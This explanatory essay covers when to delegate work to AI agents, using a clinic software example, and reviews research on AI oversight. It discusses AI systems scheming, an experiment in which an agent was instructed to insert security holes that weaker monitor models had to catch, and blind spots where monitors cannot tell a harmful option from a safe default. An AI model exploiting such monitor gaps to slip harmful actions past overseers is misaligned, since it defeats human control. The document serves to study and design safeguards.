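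Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the system is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance, even after reading them, that the theory they share is wrong and they provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, some 50 times higher, even though nobody made a mistake within any single paper.

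Bowkis and colleagues say such links arise because the agents share training data and methods, human reviewers have the same biases, and papers use common research methods. Papers can be linked as a group even if no two of them are linked as a pair. The links can also change suddenly, for example if a new system learns to do something that many earlier papers had ruled out. A reader could rely on a few key papers instead, but would then have to trust whoever picked them.

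One of the paper's authors, Geoffrey Irving, helped to propose debate in 2018. The paper concludes that debate and similar methods don't yet have a satisfactory way to recombine uncertain, correlated answers. It proposes to:

- develop oversight methods that account for these links, and test them on tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't;
- find out when training on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks they can't;
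- have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them;
- have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help.

These are plans for research, and the paper doesn't measure how strongly real safety evidence is correlated. Its warning still applies to the clinic, because passed tests, a clean screen and a favourable review from an AI critic may all depend on the assumption that attackers come from outside the clinic's network. The manager can ask the specialist which assumption, if wrong, would undermine the most checks, and then pay for one check that doesn't depend on it.

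### A procedure for deciding

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list features of a task that bear on whether to delegate it, including how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can verify the result and whether its effects can be undone. The manager can turn these into a procedure:

1. Estimate the loss from one undetected fault, including harm to people outside the organisation.
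2. Work out how much of that loss would remain after everything possible had been undone.
3. Estimate how soon the fault would show, and how much would depend on the work by then.
4. Measure the joint miss rate of the checks she can afford. The expected loss per item is the share of items that are flawed × the joint miss rate × the loss from a fault.
5. Add the price of the agent and the checks, and compare the total with the best alternative, such as hiring people or buying a standard product.

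| What she finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The total is lower than for the alternative, and she could bear the worst single fault | Delegate |
| The estimates are uncertain, but faults would show at a small scale before they did much harm | Delegate in stages |
| Only some actions could do serious harm, and a cautious option exists for those | Restrict the agent to cautious actions |
| The total is higher than for the alternative, or she couldn't bear the worst fault and can't rule it out | Decline |

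Before deciding not to delegate, she can try to split the task. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing work until somebody can verify each part. They acknowledge that strict monitoring of high-stakes work can make people cheaper than AI, and that small, safe tasks may not justify an elaborate procedure.

If she delegates in stages, she should decide in advance what result would justify the next stage. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) describes a hospital discharge agent that has to cut delays by at least 20% over 90 cases. For code review, it rejects an agent in favour of a simpler AI tool. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends recording how often reviewers accept faulty work and using those records to raise or lower an agent's autonomy. Lowering autonomy should be routine, because pressure to be productive tends to raise it.

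### Restricting an agent to cautious actions

Overman and Bayati describe a way to adjust how cautious an agent must be. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One option is always a cautious default, such as leaving the code alone or referring the question to a person. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, also score every option. An option's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of the default. The system then carries out the option with the highest value of:

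usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets the level of caution. Suppose an agent can rewrite a module, make a small repair or do nothing:

| Option | Usefulness | Penalty | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Small repair | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With no caution, the system chooses the rewrite. At 0.5 it chooses the repair, and from 1.5 upwards it does nothing. After each action, somebody reports whether it did harm, and λ changes by:

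step size × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. With a target of 5% harmful actions and a step size of 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one.

Overman and Bayati prove that the share of harmful actions can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks as the agent takes more actions. If λ starts at zero in the example, the limit is 5% + 6/n after n actions, or 11% after 100 actions and 5.6% after 1,000. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. If each report can arrive up to 50 actions late, the limits rise to 61% and 10.6%, so the guarantee is of little use early on when faults take a long time to appear.

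The guarantee also holds only if the default is harmless and the overseers score every other option differently from it. If no overseer can distinguish a harmful option from the default, that option's penalty is zero and no level of caution excludes it. Someone must also notice the harm. If the clinic notices only one harmful action in five, an observed rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 25%. If it notices none, λ keeps falling until the agent is unrestricted.

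In a test on 300 real software problems, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each. For the most thorough solution, there was a 50% chance that the agent was also told to insert a security hole. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the quickest solution was the default.

| Target for insecure solutions | Insecure solutions chosen | Problems solved |
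|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No restriction | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but at the 5% target it solved only about seven more problems than the default alone and let through 15 insecure solutions. The researchers also knew which solutions carried the instruction, so every report of harm was immediate and correct. A clinic would have to pay a specialist for such reports.

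Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. The manager could use it for small changes to the booking screens, but she needs a flat prohibition on deleting patient records.

### The same checks on three tasks

Suppose a firm of human programmers would charge $450 per module for the clinic's software and leave 2% of modules flawed. A flaw in any of the 40 modules that handle patient records costs $32,000. The table compares the options for one of these modules.

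| Option | Price, including checks | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | $450 | $640 | $1,090 |
| Agent, no check | $100 | $3,200 | $3,300 |
| Agent, one specialist | $300 | $640 | $940 |
| Agent, two specialists with independent errors | $500 | $128 | $628 |
| Agent, two specialists, 15% of flaws invisible to both | $500 | $489 | $989 |

With one specialist checking its work, the agent costs less than the human programmers. A second specialist is worth the fee if the two make independent mistakes, but not if both miss the same 15%. In the other 360 modules, where a flaw costs $2,000, even unchecked agent work costs $300 in total, against $490 for the human programmers. The manager can therefore delegate the order, as long as a specialist examines the records modules and a sample of the rest, and no module can delete all the records.

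Introducing the system in stages would help with the booking screens, because the receptionists at one desk would soon notice most faults. It would help much less with security. If a flaw has no visible effect, she will learn almost nothing about it from a month of use without apparent problems, with only a few real patients. At each stage, she needs the specialist to attack the system, preferably while it holds only invented patient records.

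Suppose a medical service applies a screen and a doctor, with the same catch rates, to an AI agent's answers to patients. As before, 10% of the answers are wrong and the doctor sees only those the screen flags, so 4% of all answers reach patients with an undetected error. That may be acceptable for questions about dry skin, because a patient who gets the wrong cream will notice and try another. But suppose patients ask whether to stop taking a blood thinner before a dental procedure, and one in 20 of the wrong answers they receive leads to a stroke. One patient in 500 would then have a stroke, which is far too many when patients could call a pharmacist instead.

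The patient's judgement would add little protection, since the lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' study accepted most of the low-accuracy answers. A low average error rate is also less reassuring to a patient who makes the decision only once. The service should therefore let the agent explain a treatment and help the patient prepare questions, but refer any change of medicine to a pharmacist or doctor. The cautious default must suit the case, because waiting for an appointment could harm someone with chest pain.

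For research, the loss from an error depends on what later work relies on the result. Suppose an agent produces ten results, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and a specialist who catches 80% of errors checks them all. Each result has a 2% chance of containing an undetected error. In the clinic's order, the same rate would mean eight flawed modules that each do limited damage. But a research programme that needs all ten results to be right has an 18% chance of including at least one error. If errors had a common cause, that figure would be lower, because they would cluster in fewer programmes. But when the ten results are supposed to confirm one another, errors with a common cause make the conclusion less reliable.

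Researchers in many fields correct such errors as they go. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. A laboratory can delegate in stages by first running a cheap experiment that would fail if the result were false, and only then starting the expensive work. This doesn't work if the result is that a powerful AI system is safe to release, because the first clear sign of an error may be the harm itself. In that case, the people responsible shouldn't rely on the agent's research alone, even if it has passed the same checks.

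### Signs that the checks are getting worse

The manager should repeat the planted-flaw test regularly. A specialist who catches 80% of flaws should find about 32 of 40. Such a specialist would find 26 or fewer by chance only about one time in 50, so the manager should investigate a result that low.

Flaws reported by patients, other clinics or security researchers are especially informative because they got past every check, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence that few flaws remain. If the manager believed two flaws remained in her order and outsiders found six, her estimate of the joint miss rate was probably too low. She should record which checks each flaw passed and have a programmer search for others like it.

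Critics that always agree are another warning sign. If two critics each catch 80% of planted flaws independently, they should disagree on about a third of the flaws. If they never disagree, the second critic adds nothing, and she should replace it with a different kind of check.

A long run of clean results can also make reviewers less careful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts in which 30% of the entries were wrong. The reviewer looked up about seven fewer entries per draft when the prompt gave the error rate as 3% than when it gave the true rate. The experiment didn't test people, but a specialist who has found nothing for months may well react the same way. The manager therefore shouldn't tell the specialist which modules other checks have passed.

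### Testing whether staff still understand the work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing the people who approve AI work as well as the work itself. Their proposal is for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, partly at random, and study it without telling the people responsible.
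2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. The staff explain the design, how the software behaves, what decisions they made and what the results show. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person must understand it well enough to answer.
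5. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the staff have made up the gap. Repeated failures cost the team its right to release anything and can force the company to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no disciplinary action.

A small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If staff don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one example. If they don't understand 5% of it, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

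Bodkin and colleagues also studied human code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with signs of AI use and to 46% on other changes. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention to each line, though some may have had less to object to. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use still received human review.

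Nobody has yet piloted comprehension audits. Someone can understand a design well and still miss a flaw in it, so these audits can't replace a search for faults. The clinic manager couldn't conduct an audit herself, but she could have a second specialist ask the supplier's staff to explain three randomly chosen records modules. If nobody at the supplier can explain how a module keeps out a former employee, she should not install it.

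### When specialists stop practising

All these arrangements depend on specialists who can still find faults without AI. The best evidence on whether they lose that skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested for this loss. Before four Polish centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors there found adenomas, a type of growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study had no control group, so the season or a change in patients may explain some of the drop.

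A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

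The two results don't necessarily conflict. AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate decline. Neither study followed doctors who had used AI for many years, and we can't tell from them how quickly a software security specialist would lose the ability to find flaws.

The clinic can guard against a loss of skill at little cost. The manager could have the specialist examine 40 randomly chosen modules a year without AI help, some with planted flaws, for about $8,000 plus the cost of planting. The results would show whether the specialist's unassisted catch rate was falling. If she hires a security firm, she can ask for the records that Bauer suggests an insurer might inspect: training logs, practice drills for cases where the AI fails, and staffing rosters. She should also find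 out whether the firm still trains beginners to do the work unaided.
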